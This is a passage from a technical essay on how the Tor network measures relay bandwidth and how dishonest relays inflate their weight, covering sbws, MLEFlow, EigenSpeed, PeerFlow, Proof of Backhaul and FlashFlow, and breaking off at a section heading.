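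Forwarding a test stream at 1 MB/s proves that a relay had at least that much capacity at the time, unless its operator interfered with the measurement. Any weight above that level depends on the operator's own report.

### The scanners in use in 2026

Tor's bandwidth authorities still appear to run sbws. Most of them were running it by February 2022, when Georg Koppen of the Tor Project announced a successor in *onbasca* (Koppen, 2022). He wrote that the team had learned from sbws that it needed a program that was more robust and easier to test, and that it wanted to build new load-balancing features on top of that program. The successor, onbasca, stores its measurements in a database instead of text files. It also uses TorFlow's scaling, so it would not necessarily end the problem of false claims.

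A developer's note in the July 2023 release of sbws described it as in maintenance, consistent with the plan to replace it. But the Tor Project released substantial updates in 2024 and on 13 October 2025, when it published version 2.2.0. That version includes an upload option that developers can test without modifying the "production instances", which suggests that sbws was still in regular use. It also no longer prioritizes relays that often fail their tests, because an attacker could have used them to tie up the scanner.

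In June 2026, the Tor Project's *README* still described onbasca as a scanner for ordinary relays, with a companion program for bridges, which are unlisted entry relays for users whose governments block Tor. The continued work on sbws suggests that onbasca has not replaced it for ordinary relays, although the project has not formally withdrawn onbasca.

The number of bandwidth authorities has risen from six in 2019 to seven. In late May 2026, 1aeo's *View Relay "SSDNodesNLexit2"* showed that six of the seven had measured this exit. Their median result was 184 kbit/s, about 1/800 of the relay's observed bandwidth of 147 Mbit/s. The relay had restarted less than four hours earlier and the authorities' values for it varied widely, so a fault, a temporary overload or out-of-date results could explain the gap as well as a lie could. The formula lowers the relay's weight in the same way for all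 of these causes.

### Estimating capacity without the relay's report

Tor's scanners have one more piece of information that the formula does not use: they know roughly how many users each relay should have, because the consensus weights determine how often clients choose it. Darir, Borisov, Dullerud and three co-authors built a method called MLEFlow on this in 2022. If a relay of capacity *C* divides its bandwidth equally among *x* user paths and one test, the test runs at

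*m* = *C* / (*x* + 1)

The scanner measures *m* but not *x*. It can estimate *x* as *λw*, where *λ* is the expected number of paths through the network and *w* is the relay's chance of selection. The real number varies randomly around this average, so MLEFlow uses the relay's whole history to pick the capacity that makes its measurements most likely. For a single measurement, the answer is approximately *m*(*λw* + 1). If clients build a million paths and choose a relay for 0.01% of them, it should have about 100 users. A test speed of 20 KB/s then gives an estimated capacity of about 2 MB/s. If the relay's weight were ten times too high, it would have about 1,000 users and the test would run at about 2 KB/s, so the estimate would still be about 2 MB/s.

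MLEFlow assumes that users take all the bandwidth they can get, which is often untrue. Suppose a relay of 100 Mbit/s has 50 users, each of whom needs only 1 Mbit/s. The test download takes the unused 50 Mbit/s. MLEFlow assumes that each of the 51 paths gets the same 50 Mbit/s, so it estimates the relay's capacity at about 2,550 Mbit/s.

Darir and colleagues designed DiProber to detect this situation. It measures the speed of one test, then starts another while the first is still running. On the relay with spare capacity, the first test gets 50 Mbit/s, and the two then get 25 Mbit/s each. The halving shows that the tests are sharing unused bandwidth, so DiProber adds the first result to the users' expected consumption, which gives 50 + 50 × 1 = 100 Mbit/s. If the same relay had 98 users who wanted more than they were getting, the speed would fall only from 1.01 to 1.00 Mbit/s. DiProber would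 then multiply the later speed by the expected number of paths, including both tests, and again get 100 Mbit/s.

The researchers compared the methods in a simulated network of 6,037 relays, with capacities taken from Tor's June 2020 consensus. They ran 50 rounds of measurement, starting from equal weights. The table shows the average errors when users took all the available bandwidth.

| Method | Exits | Guards | Middle relays |
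|---|---|---|---|
| DiProber, using all past measurements | under 10% | 18% | 14% |
| MLEFlow | under 10% | about 25% | about 25% |
| TorFlow's feedback version | 72% | 75% | 75% |

When the researchers limited users' demand to about 60% of the network's capacity, DiProber's average error stayed below 25% for every type of relay. MLEFlow's error remained fairly low for exits but rose above 45% for guards and middle relays. The table's errors of 72% and 75% are for the version of TorFlow that Tor abandoned. The researchers also simulated the formula Tor uses now and found it less accurate than MLEFlow and DiProber on the fully loaded network.

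These results come from a simplified network without dishonest relays. DiProber also assumes that an average user's bandwidth consumption is known to the scanner and that the measurements contain no noise. Darir and colleagues acknowledge that noise would make it hard to tell whether the speed had exactly halved. Tor's stream limit would also hold both tests to 11 MB/s on a fast relay with plenty of unused capacity, so the speed would not halve. DiProber would then treat the relay as busy and, with 1,000 expected users, estimate its capacity at about 11 GB/s. The scanner would need to run each test over several streams to avoid this.

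Tor has adopted neither method, and sbws still uses TorFlow's scaling. Both methods would remove what Darir and colleagues call the simplest and most effective attack on TorFlow, because a relay's own bandwidth figure does not affect the estimate. But they still depend on the relay treating the test like any other traffic. On a busy relay, the estimate rises in proportion to the test's speed, so an operator who could recognise the test and give it ten times a user's share of bandwidth would raise the estimate about tenfold.

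## Relays that treat test traffic differently

An operator can deceive a bandwidth test without reporting a false figure. In selective service, the relay forwards the test download as fast as it can but slows or drops its users' traffic, so the scanner records a speed that users never get. The relay does carry the test data at the recorded speed, whereas Bauer's malicious relays claimed 1.5 MB/s without ever having carried traffic at that rate.

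*PeerFlow* (Johnson, Jansen and colleagues, 2017) treats false bandwidth reports and selective service, in which a relay favours test traffic, as separate attacks and calls selective service the subtler one. A false report appears in a public descriptor, where someone may notice a gross exaggeration, whereas a relay that favours tests produces much the same test results as a fast relay with few users.

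Both of Tor's scanners give a relay more weight if its test runs faster than the network average. In the previous section's example, nine users and one test shared a 10 Mbit/s relay and each got 1 Mbit/s. If the network average is also 1 Mbit/s, an operator who cuts off the users whenever a test arrives can let the test run at up to 10 Mbit/s and raise the relay's weight up to tenfold, even though the relay reports its own bandwidth honestly.

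Selective service also disables the correction that limits false claims. A relay that claims 100 times its capacity normally attracts so many users that its tests slow down, and its inflation settles at a factor of about 10. If the relay drops those users, its tests stay fast, and the two tricks together could yield an inflation factor of 100 × 10 = 1,000. In practice, the cap on weights, the speed of the partner relay and Tor's limit on a single stream would keep the gain lower.

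### Why the tests stand out

The bandwidth authorities' network addresses are public. Sendner and colleagues point out that a relay can therefore recognise a test from one of them as soon as the first packet arrives. The web server that supplies the test file also has a fixed address.

A test circuit has two relays. The first connects to the scanner and the second to the web server, so the relay under test sees a known address in either position. In a user's three-relay circuit, the middle relay sees only other relays. Since 2024, sbws has put every relay it tests in the first position, next to the scanner. The circuit's length is also a clue that the traffic is a test, since two relays are too few to give a user anonymity.

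Johnson and colleagues found that TorFlow checked neither the server's certificate nor the content or length of the download, so a malicious exit could send back a short reply of its own instead of fetching the file. That would have been forgery rather than selective service. The encrypted download of random data in sbws prevents the forgery, but an operator can still give the download priority.

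### From tenfold to 177-fold

Johnson and colleagues credit Biryukov and colleagues with observing that relays can detect tests and favour them. Biryukov's team did this in 2013 while working on unmasking hidden services. The consensus listed each of their relays at about 5,000 KB/s, but each provided users with only 400 KB/s, an inflation factor of 12.5. In a 2014 master's thesis at the University of Luxembourg, Thill showed that relays could identify test circuits by their known addresses. According to Traudt and colleagues, this increased relay weight by a factor of 89.

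The most cited figure, 177, comes from an experiment by Johnson and colleagues. They simulated a private Tor network with 498 relays, 7,500 clients, four directory authorities and one bandwidth authority running TorFlow. They picked an exit with a 300 Mbit/s link and ran the simulation three times with it behaving honestly. In six more runs, the exit forwarded only test circuits and reported a bandwidth of 125,000 KB/s, or 1 Gbit/s, more than three times its link speed.

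| | Honest exit | Attacking exit |
|---|---|---|
| Median traffic carried | 22.5 MiB/s | 0.2 MiB/s |
| Standard deviation | 5.9 MiB/s | 0.1 MiB/s |
| Median share of consensus weight | 7% | 11% |
| Standard deviation | 1 percentage point | 5 percentage points |

The inflation factor compares the weight the exit received per unit of traffic in the two cases:

(11 ÷ 7) × (22.5 ÷ 0.2) = 1.57 × 112.5 ≈ 177

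Nearly all of the factor of 177 comes from the fall in traffic. The exit's share of the weight grew by a little over half, from 7% to 11%, while its traffic fell to less than a hundredth of what it had been. Traudt and colleagues later describe the 177 as an increase in the relay's weight, and Sendner and colleagues describe it as an increase in the relay's measured bandwidth and its chance of selection. Neither description fits such a small rise in share. Thill's 89, which Traudt and colleagues describe in the same words, may be the same kind of ratio.

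Johnson and colleagues estimate that an adversary with 1% of Tor's bandwidth could attract 64% of client connections, and the formula for an inflated share gives the same result (1.77 / 2.76 = 64%). Bandwidth here has to mean traffic carried rather than capacity, because the exit kept its 300 Mbit/s link throughout the attack and could use it whenever a test arrived. The cost of the attack therefore depends on how the operator is billed. An operator who pays by the gigabyte would save more than 99% of the bill, while one who pays a flat rate for the link would gain only the extra weight, unless the idle capacity could be used elsewhere, for example by other relays on the same machine.

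The experiment also does not isolate the effect of selective service, because every attacking run included the false report. The false report might have caused the whole rise in weight, while dropping the users caused the fall in traffic. The factor is also imprecise. If the 0.2 MiB/s was rounded from a value between 0.15 and 0.25, the factor could be anywhere from about 140 to 235, before allowing for the large variation in the attacking exit's weight.

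With selective service, the attacker avoids the expense of carrying traffic but can still try to identify users. Johnson and colleagues note that the attacker can use the same early linking as Bauer's relays and then stall the connection.

### Hiding the test

If relays cheat because they recognise tests, Tor could try to make its tests look like ordinary traffic. Greubel and colleagues proposed this as part of SmarTor, a design that moves the bandwidth authorities' work to a blockchain and protected hardware. SmarTor would test each relay in the middle of a three-relay circuit, between a randomly chosen guard and exit, so the relay would see neither the scanner's address nor the web server's. This would put a heavier load on Tor, because three relays would have to carry each test instead of two.

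Johnson and colleagues had already identified a difficulty with hiding tests. Ordinary clients seldom choose some relays, such as guards and exits, for the middle position, so testing an exit there arouses suspicion. If a scanner instead tests the exit at the end of the circuit, where users normally put it, the exit sees the destination, which also gives its operator a clue.

Sendner and colleagues tested whether an operator could recognise a three-relay test from the traffic alone. They ran a relay on the live network and built a scanner that placed this relay in the middle of three-relay circuits and downloaded files of 16 to 100 MB. The relay recorded about 3.4 GB of this test traffic and 118 GB of users' traffic. They then trained a neural network to distinguish the two. They hid the addresses and ports and left out the encrypted contents, so the network could use only the rest of the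 packet headers and the time between packets.

Sendner and colleagues scored the classifier by F1, which combines the proportion of flagged packets that belonged to tests with the proportion of test packets that it flagged. A perfect score is 100%. The classifier alone reached only 67% for test traffic because it wrongly flagged too many users' packets. The researchers then added a second program that considered the classifier's results for five successive packets together, and the score rose above 99% for both kinds of traffic. The calculation took less than half a millisecond. The researchers concluded that three-relay tests are not an effective defence.

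The classifier may have learned to distinguish large downloads from light use, in which case it might also flag a user who was downloading a film. The test connections averaged about 520 packets, even though the researchers cut all connections off at 1,000, while the users' connections averaged about eight. All the test traffic came from one scanner design and passed through one relay, so a differently designed test might be harder to spot.

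These doubts help the defender less than they seem to, because the operator can tolerate many false alarms. An operator who mistakes a user's download for a test gives that user good service and uses a little more bandwidth. Missing a test is worse for the operator, since the scanner would then record the poor speed that users get. A program that flagged every large download would therefore work well. The scanner cannot easily avoid large downloads, because a handful of packets would reveal little about how much a relay can carry.

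*SmartMeasurer* (2023) proposes a different way to disguise tests: randomly chosen guards take turns as measurers. A relay that receives traffic from a guard cannot tell from the address whether the guard is forwarding a user's data or running a test. The scheme depends on most guards being trustworthy, and it still downloads its files from a predefined web server. It also hides who is measuring but not the size and timing of the packets, the kind of clue that Sendner's classifier used. In 2022 Darir and colleagues called stealthier testing an open research question, and neither proposal has clearly answered it.

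### What a recognisable test can prove

The case against relying on such tests does not depend on the details of Tor. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The prover can recognise a test while it is still running.
2. The prover can move resources to the test quickly enough to improve the result, and move them back afterwards.
3. A good result therefore shows what the prover can do while watched, but not what it does the rest of the time.

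Tor's current tests satisfy both premises. A relay can recognize a test from a single packet. The five downloads of an sbws measurement normally take 25 seconds or more, so a relay that drops its users at the start has ample time to benefit. Even if the relay needed a classifier to recognize the test, the delay would be negligible.

Instead of disguising a test, a verifier can try to leave the operator too little time to prepare for it. FlashFlow, by Traudt and colleagues, takes this approach. It runs each test at a secret, randomly chosen time and limits it to about 30 seconds, which leaves an operator little time to bring in capacity from elsewhere. The operator can still drop users' traffic during the test, however, because that needs no preparation.

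Even if a relay treats test traffic differently, an unforged test shows that it had at least the measured capacity at that moment. Testing also makes cheating more expensive, because a false report requires no capacity, while selective service requires the operator to have the tested capacity available whenever a test might come. That may be enough for a verifier who wants to stop people without fast equipment from claiming a large weight.

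A test result is not enough for a verifier who wants to know what service users will receive, which Tor needs to know to distribute its traffic well. It also doesn't set an upper limit on capacity, because a prover who wants to appear slow can hold back during the test.

The same argument suggests that the value of a speed test on accelerators would depend on the claim being tested, though the Tor researchers did not apply it to accelerators. A customer who tests a rented cluster could learn that its links can reach the promised speed, but not that they will do so when the provider is busy with other customers. An inspector enforcing a maximum link speed would learn very little from a slow result, because the operator could have slowed the links for the test.

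The remaining option is to replace test traffic with measurements of the traffic that relays already carry for users. A relay can then improve its result only by serving that traffic well or by faking traffic. Sendner and colleagues believe that only methods of this kind could resist inflation, but they add that the existing ones have weaknesses, including Sybil identities, where one party runs many relays that appear to be independent.

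## Measurement by other relays and by paid witnesses

Tor's relays constantly exchange user traffic, so each can record how fast the others forward it. Because these measurements come from ordinary traffic, a dishonest operator has no separate test to recognise. Snader and Borisov's *A Tune-up for Tor* (2008) proposed using these measurements in place of self-reports and called the method opportunistic measurement. However, some of the relays supplying the measurements may belong to the attacker.

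Each relay would report its highest recent speed with each peer, and clients would rank relays by the median of the speeds reported for them. The two researchers saw up to 800 relays contacted in a single day, when Tor had about 1,000, so a typical relay would have many witnesses. An attacker who supplies fewer than half of the reports on a relay cannot push the median above the highest honest report. But the median counts a slow relay's report as much as a fast one's, so an attacker could supply a majority of the reports by running many cheap relays.

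To see how well such records predict speed, Snader and Borisov downloaded a 1 MB file about 22,000 times through randomly chosen middle relays, using the same entry and exit each time. Earlier downloads through a relay were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.63 on logarithmic scales, followed by advertised bandwidth at 0.57 and the records of a single observing relay at 0.48. Snader and Borisov expected the records to predict better if several relays pooled them. The records were also less biased than advertised bandwidth, which was usually too high, but like self-reports they don't measure unused capacity.

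### EigenSpeed

Pooling the records raises the question of whose to believe. Snader and Borisov, in *EigenSpeed* (2009), gave more say to relays that others had found fast, because a slow relay cannot see past its own bottleneck. They start from a matrix *T*, in which *T*(*i*,*j*) is the speed that relay *i* recorded for a single stream of traffic with relay *j*. In a Tor version, the directory authorities would collect these speeds and turn them into weights:

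1. Set each relay's entry for itself to 0, because a relay should not vouch for itself.
2. Replace *T*(*i*,*j*) and *T*(*j*,*i*) with the smaller of the two, because both ends of a connection should have seen the same speed.
3. Divide each row by its sum to get a new matrix *M*.
4. Divide the whole weight equally among a few trusted relays, call this list of weights *v*₀, and repeatedly compute *v*ₙ₊₁ = *v*ₙ*M* until the weights barely change.

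In each round, every relay passes its current weight to its peers in proportion to the speeds it recorded with them. The weights approach the principal eigenvector of *M*, the one set of weights that another round would leave unchanged. Suppose three relays agree on the following speeds in MB/s:

| | A | B | C | Row sum | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 40% |
| B | 5 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 35% |
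| C | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 25% |

If A is the only trusted relay, it starts with all the weight. After one round, A has none, B has 62.5% and C has 37.5%. After two rounds, A has 67.1%, B has 15.0% and C has 17.9%. The weights keep swinging by smaller amounts until they settle at 40%, 35% and 25%. Because the matrix is symmetric, each relay's final weight is its row sum divided by the total of all the row sums.

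A relay gains nothing by lying alone. If C claims 30 MB/s with A, the authorities still use A's figure of 3. If C reports 0 for its peers to avoid passing weight on, it cuts itself off from them. But if B and C both claim 20 MB/s with each other, the smaller claim is also 20, so the authorities accept it. The row sums become 8, 25 and 23, and the joint share of B and C rises from 60% to 86% without either relay sending any extra data.

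Snader and Borisov called this a "fat pipe" attack and used two defences against it. First, they stopped the iteration early, because weight that starts with honest relays takes many rounds to build up in a group that has only low-bandwidth connections to everyone else. In a simulation with ten colluding relays, the group still had an inflation factor of about 4, and one of them rose from 287th place to 3rd. Second, they compared each relay's row with the final weights and removed any relay whose row differed too much. This caught seven of the ten, and the other three gained only slightly from lying.

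### Colluding relays and framed ones

Johnson and colleagues turned these defences against honest relays. They attacked the version in Snader's doctoral thesis, which also removes any relay whose weight grows by more than 10% between the first and second rounds. In their framing attack, the malicious relays exchange traffic at normal speeds with the trusted relays and the honest relays they want to frame, and refuse to exchange it with any others. They receive weight from the trusted relays in the first round and pass much of it to the framed relays in the second, which makes the framed relays' weights jump.

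The researchers calculated the effect for a 2015 consensus with 5,589 usable relays. If 1,118 of these were trusted, 558 malicious relays holding 2.83% of the bandwidth could frame 559 honest ones, whose weights grew by more than 20%. An attacker could then repeat this with new relays to remove more honest ones. To protect the framed relays, the authorities would have to raise the 10% limit to more than 20%, which would make a second attack possible.

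In that attack, the malicious relays provide normal speeds to the trusted relays, serve no other honest relays, and report 15 to 100 times the normal speed among themselves. The trusted relays measure normal speeds, so the final weights differ from the honest relays' rows at least as much as from the malicious relays' rows. Any threshold strict enough to catch the malicious relays would also remove every honest relay not on the trusted list.

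| Trusted relays | Malicious relays | Malicious share of bandwidth | Malicious share of weight | Inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 (5%) | 4,191 | 3.49% | 98.2% | 28.1 |
| 559 (10%) | 2,235 | 3.70% | 93.9% | 25.4 |
| 1,118 (20%) | 1,117 | 3.70% | 79.5% | 21.5 |
| 1,677 (30%) | 1,397 | 6.52% | 48.5% | 7.4 |

The introduction to the same work gives a factor of up to 420, but the highest factor in these results is 28.1. The attack also needs more than a thousand malicious relays, which is easy only for someone with many network addresses. Even so, the table shows that a list of trusted relays does not protect the system by itself. In EigenSpeed, the trusted relays only determine where the weight starts, and the false speeds then keep it among the colluders.

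An attacker could gain weight more easily by adding new relays. EigenSpeed gives each relay it cannot yet evaluate an equal share of the weight, 1/*n* in a network of *n* relays. Johnson and colleagues point out that 20,000 hijacked computers joining 7,000 honest relays would hold over 74% of the weight while contributing almost no bandwidth.

Tor never used EigenSpeed because, according to the Tor Project's *Evaluate Active EigenSpeed/Hybrid Eigenspeed*, the passive version could not measure fast relays. This is probably the same problem that TorFlow's test downloads had, since EigenSpeed also relies on the speed of single streams. The developers considered using EigenSpeed only for slow relays, or having relays send each other a handful of test packets, but saw both as research projects.

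### PeerFlow

PeerFlow, Johnson and colleagues' own design, has relays count bytes instead of timing streams. A large relay with many users moves more bytes than a small one even if all their streams run at the same speed. The witnesses are the largest relays, which together make up 75% of the capacity in each circuit position. Each witness counts the bytes it exchanges with every other relay and adds random noise to hide the route of any one user's traffic. It then estimates each relay's total traffic by dividing the noisy count by its own chance of being selected. For example, a guard that clients choose 1% of the time and that has exchanged 2 GB with relay R estimates R's total traffic at 200 GB.

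The directory authorities sort the estimates for R, discard the top and bottom 25.6% by voting weight, and combine the rest. A witness's voting weight depends on the capacity it has already demonstrated, so even many slow relays together have little influence. The authorities change voting weights only occasionally, so an attacker must carry traffic for a while before gaining influence. If Tor trusts some relays, their estimate of R's traffic sets a ceiling on the result, which limits inflation. A fraction of that estimate sets a floor, which limits how far malicious witnesses can lower an honest relay's result.

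An attacker can still make a given amount of traffic count for more than it should. Johnson and colleagues break this down into three tricks:

- The authorities estimate a relay's traffic separately from witnesses on the client's side and on the destination's side, and use the larger figure, because a middle relay's traffic shows up on both. A relay that exchanges traffic on one side only can double its estimate.
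- Dealing only with witnesses, and ignoring the 25% of capacity that counts nothing, gains a factor of 1/0.75 = 1.33.
- Avoiding the witnesses whose low estimates the authorities will discard gains a factor of 1/(1 − 0.256) = 1.34.

Together these give a factor of about 3.6. PeerFlow also lets a relay's weight exceed its demonstrated capacity by 25%, which raises the factor to about 4.5. The attacker can use the extra weight to gain voting weight and repeat the process, but Johnson and colleagues calculated that an attacker with at most 4% of the network's capacity would stay below a factor of 4.6, even with no trusted relays.

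Once an attacker has more than 25.6% of the voting weight, its own false estimates survive the trimming, and only the trusted relays' ceiling holds it back. Let *τ* be the share of capacity that trusted relays provide in each position. They assume that they see a fraction *τ* of a relay's traffic, and divide their count by *τ*. If the attacker sends all its traffic to them, and only on one side, its estimate is too high by a factor of

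1/*τ* × 2 = 2/*τ*

At *τ* = 0.2, the inflation factor is at most 10. An attacker with 1% of the capacity could then get up to 9.1% of the weight, and one with 5% could get up to a third. Johnson and colleagues thought that trusted relays could realistically carry 15% to 25% of Tor's traffic, which would limit the inflation factor to 13.3 and 8 respectively. In May 2015, the 60 largest relays held over 20% of the weight, and organisations close to the Tor Project ran many of the largest.

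Counting bytes alone would give honest relays too little weight, because it misses unused capacity. PeerFlow therefore lets a relay report what it could have carried, but the authorities add at most 25% to the capacity it has demonstrated. If the relay handles the extra traffic, the next increase starts from the higher figure. Growing tenfold takes 11 increases of 25%. The PeerFlow paper estimates a median measurement period of 27.7 hours, weighted by capacity, so this growth would take about 13 days. A relay that falls well short of the traffic expected of it goes on probation and has to make up the difference by exchanging dummy traffic with the witnesses.

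Peers have no records of a new relay, so its first weight comes from test downloads by a bandwidth authority. The relay can recognise these tests and prioritise them over other traffic. Johnson and colleagues say that this stage is "not intended as a security barrier". They restrict new relays to the middle position, where a relay sees neither the user's address nor the destination, and suggest limiting new relays' combined share of selections to about 5% until peers have measured them.

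In simulations without attackers, PeerFlow's weights were typically wrong by a factor of 2.7, compared with 10.5 for TorFlow. The network carried slightly less traffic under PeerFlow, 427 MiB/s in the median second against 438 under TorFlow. But the prototype lacked probation, and Mitseva, Engel and Panchenko (2020), in *Analyzing PeerFlow*, found problems when they worked out how to implement it. Many relays could not return to normal status after one measurement period. More seriously, attackers with little bandwidth obtained estimates well above PeerFlow's theoretical bounds. An implementation therefore may not achieve the figures of 4.6 and 2/*τ*, which come from a mathematical model.

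PeerFlow also allows a form of selective service, because peers can count the bytes a relay carries but cannot tell who originated them. Johnson and colleagues describe an attacker that severely slows users' connections and fills the link with its own dummy traffic through selected witnesses. The byte count is still evidence of the relay's capacity, but much weaker evidence of how well it serves users.

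### Paying for proven bandwidth

Paying relays for bandwidth gives witnesses a new reason to collude, because they can share the reward for a false report. In 2014, researchers at Yale and the US Naval Research Laboratory proposed TorCoin, a digital currency that relays would earn by forwarding traffic. According to CoinDesk (2014), the scheme first shuffles the relays' public keys and replaces them with temporary ones, so participants cannot readily tell who owns which key. It then assigns circuits to users, and every relay on a circuit earns coins for the data that passes through.

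The assignment matters because the members of a circuit are the witnesses to its traffic. An operator who could choose all three relays would choose its own and collect coins for data that no user had sent. If the shuffle is fair, an operator with 10% of the relays fills all three positions in only one circuit in 1,000, but an operator with 50% does so in one in eight. TorCoin also rewards throughput, so a fast relay with no users cannot prove its capacity. TorCoin's designers never produced a working implementation.

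*From Onions to Shallots* (Jansen, Miller and colleagues, 2014) proposes a related scheme that pays relays in proportion to the bandwidth they contribute, using coins that buy priority for traffic on Tor. The scheme needs some other secure method to measure that bandwidth.

*Proof of Backhaul* (Sheng, Yadav and colleagues, 2022) describes such a measurement for a different kind of network, in which individuals earn tokens for hosting wireless access points. The host is the prover and makes a claim about the access point's backhaul, the broadband link that connects it to the internet. The witnesses, called challengers, are ordinary machines whose links can be much slower than the one they test. A trusted verifier, which could be a blockchain, picks the challengers at random from a pool.

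All the challengers send packets at the same time, timed so that the combined traffic fills the prover's link. Each packet carries a digital signature, so the prover cannot make up packets it has not received. When enough have arrived, the prover returns a short hash computed from them, which the honest challengers can check against what they sent. Each challenger reports how long this took, and the verifier uses the median time.

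Corrupt challengers can report false times, but the median limits the effect as long as they are a minority. They can also withhold their packets, which would leave an honest prover waiting forever, so the protocol requires only as many packets as the honest challengers would send. In a rushing attack, corrupt challengers help a dishonest prover by sending it their packets through another route, so those packets never cross the link under test.

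Let *β* be the fraction of challengers that are corrupt. The prover has to account for a fraction 1 − *β* of all the packets, but up to *β* may have come by another route, so perhaps only 1 − 2*β* crossed the link. The verifier corrects for the worst case by multiplying the measured bandwidth by

(1 − 2*β*) / (1 − *β*)

Sheng and colleagues prove that if the corrupt share of witnesses, *β*, is below one third, a dishonest prover cannot obtain a figure above its true bandwidth. They also prove that an honest prover can establish at least 75% of its true bandwidth when *β* is 20%, and that this minimum falls to 50% as *β* approaches one third.

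They tested the protocol with ten challengers and measurements lasting about 100 milliseconds. Without an attack, an honest prover's 1,000 Mbit/s link measured 921 Mbit/s, which the correction reduced to 691, nearly a third below the link's actual bandwidth. When two corrupt challengers rushed their packets to a dishonest prover with a 250 Mbit/s link, the measurement rose to 331 Mbit/s, and the correction reduced it to 249.

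The proof assumes that no more of the chosen challengers are corrupt than the correction allows for. A small random sample often exceeds that limit. If 20% of a large pool is corrupt, about a third of samples of ten contain three or more corrupt challengers, and if three of them rush, the 75% correction would credit the prover with up to 20% too much bandwidth. Larger samples reduce this risk. The signed packets are also easy to recognise, so the prover could pause its users' traffic for a tenth of a second, much as a relay can during Tor's test downloads.

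Both PeerFlow and Proof of Backhaul need some honest witnesses. PeerFlow's bound on large attackers requires trusted relays, and Proof of Backhaul requires more than two thirds of the challengers to be honest. Adding witnesses does not help if the same party controls them. Neither paper discusses accelerators, but this requirement would be a serious obstacle there. The prover normally owns every accelerator in a cluster, so if the accelerators measured the links between them, all the measurements would come from the prover. The verifier would need to control some of the devices or have another reason to trust what they report.

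## Making a relay show its full capacity: FlashFlow

In FlashFlow, a bandwidth authority uses its own machines to send a relay more traffic than it can handle and counts how much comes back, so it doesn't need other relays to vouch for the result. Traudt and colleagues calculated that a dishonest relay could raise its result to at most 1.33 times its true capacity. In April 2020, they and Perry submitted the design to Tor's developers as proposal 316, which Tor has not adopted.

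### The protocol

The bandwidth authority runs a coordinator, which schedules the tests and calculates the results, and a team of measurers, the machines that send the test traffic. A test has six steps:

1. The coordinator connects to the relay, proves its identity with a key that the relay trusts, and tells the relay which measurers to expect.
2. The measurers open 160 connections to the relay between them. On each connection they build a circuit that contains only this relay.
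3. For 30 seconds the measurers send cells full of random bytes as fast as they can. The relay decrypts each cell and sends it back.
4. Meanwhile the relay continues to forward users' traffic, but limits it to a fixed fraction of the total, normally 25%.
5. Every second, the measurers report how many bytes came back, and the relay reports how much user traffic it forwarded.
6. The coordinator adds up the figures for each second and takes the median of the 30 sums as the relay's capacity.

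The test uses no partner relay or web server, either of which could limit the measured speed in an sbws test. The speed test that Jansen and Johnson ran on the live network in 2019 also loaded relays heavily, but it relied on each relay to report its own result, whereas FlashFlow's measurers count the returned bytes themselves. However, FlashFlow requires new software on every relay, because ordinary Tor relays do not return cells in this way.

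The large number of connections compensates for long round-trip times. A sender must keep a copy of all data that the receiver has not yet confirmed. Filling a 1 Gbit/s link with a 118-millisecond round trip requires buffering about 14 MiB, but the researchers' machines allowed only 4 to 6 MiB per connection. Their slowest measurer, in Bangalore, reached its top speed with 160 connections.

Decryption is part of the test because a relay's processor can be its bottleneck. In the laboratory, a relay with a 10 Gbit/s link forwarded only 1.25 Gbit/s, at which point Tor was using all of one processor core. A machine in California received 954 Mbit/s in a plain network test but could forward only 890 Mbit/s as a Tor relay.

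### The limit on claimed user traffic

The coordinator cannot check how much user traffic the relay forwarded during the test. If it ignored that traffic, busy relays would appear too small, and if relays stopped serving users for the test, connections would stall. FlashFlow therefore accepts the relay's claim up to a limit. Let *x* be the test traffic returned in a given second, *y* the user traffic the relay claims for that second, and *r* the largest fraction of the total that user traffic may take up. The coordinator credits the relay with *x* plus

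min(*y*, *x* · *r*/(1 − *r*))

An honest relay with capacity *C* gives users at most *rC* and leaves at least (1 − *r*)*C* for the test. Its user traffic therefore never exceeds *r*/(1 − *r*) times its test traffic, and the limit does not affect it. A dishonest relay can drop its users, devote all of *C* to the test, and claim as much user traffic as the limit allows. Its result is then

*C* + *C* · *r*/(1 − *r*) = *C*/(1 − *r*)

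The inflation factor is therefore at most 1/(1 − *r*). The choice of *r* is a compromise between security and the comfort of users:

| *r* | Maximum inflation factor | Extra capacity a 1 Gbit/s relay can claim | Test slows users on relays busier than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 111 Mbit/s | 10% of capacity |
| 25% | 1.33 | 333 Mbit/s | 25% of capacity |
| 50% | 2 | 1 Gbit/s | 50% of capacity |
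| 75% | 4 | 3 Gbit/s | 75% of capacity |

Traudt and colleagues tried this on a relay they had run on the live network for 60 days. They had limited it to 250 Mbit/s, and it carried about 50 Mbit/s for users. With *r* at 10%, user traffic fell to 25 Mbit/s during the test and recovered immediately afterwards. With *r* at 25%, the relay would not have had to slow user traffic.

FlashFlow thus still uses a self-report, but it caps a relay's credit in proportion to the capacity the relay has just demonstrated, whereas Tor's old cap was fixed. Bauer's malicious relays, which had 20 KB/s and claimed 75 times that, would have received credit for at most 27 KB/s.

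### Spot checks against forged replies

A relay might try to save effort by returning cells without decrypting them, or by sending made-up cells before the real ones arrive. To catch this, a measurer records each cell it sends with a small probability *p* and compares the reply with what it should be. The relay cannot guess the random contents and does not know which cells the measurer has recorded. If it forges *k* cells, its chance of escaping detection is

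(1 − *p*)^*k*

(In the paper by Traudt and colleagues the exponent is −*k*, a slip that would make the probability greater than 1.)

The paper suggests *p* = 1/100,000. A 1 Gbit/s relay returns about 7.3 million cells in 30 seconds, and if it forged a tenth of them, it would have about a 0.07% chance of escaping detection. Slower relays are less likely to be caught because they return fewer cells. A 10 Mbit/s relay returns about 73,000 in the same time, and could forge all of them with a 48% chance of escaping detection.

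Proposal 316 checks more often. The measurer divides its cells into groups and checks one cell, chosen at random, from each group. With groups of 125, a 10 Mbit/s relay that forges one cell per group has a 0.9% chance of getting through the whole test. For a 1 Mbit/s relay, groups of 50 still leave a 5.2% chance, but a relay that slow gains little weight by cheating. Forged cells still have to travel over the relay's outgoing link, so forgery can hide a slow processor or a slow incoming link, but not a slow outgoing link.

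Nick Mathewson, one of Tor's lead developers, suggested generating the cells from a secret key so that the measurers could check all of them without storing any. Traudt (2020) replied in *Proposal 316* that the measurers' processors had reached their limit before the relay did in the prototypes. He doubted that they could check every cell. The developers still put Mathewson's idea on their list of easy changes at a meeting that October, according to the notes in *Update to Proposal 316*.

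### Secret and random timing

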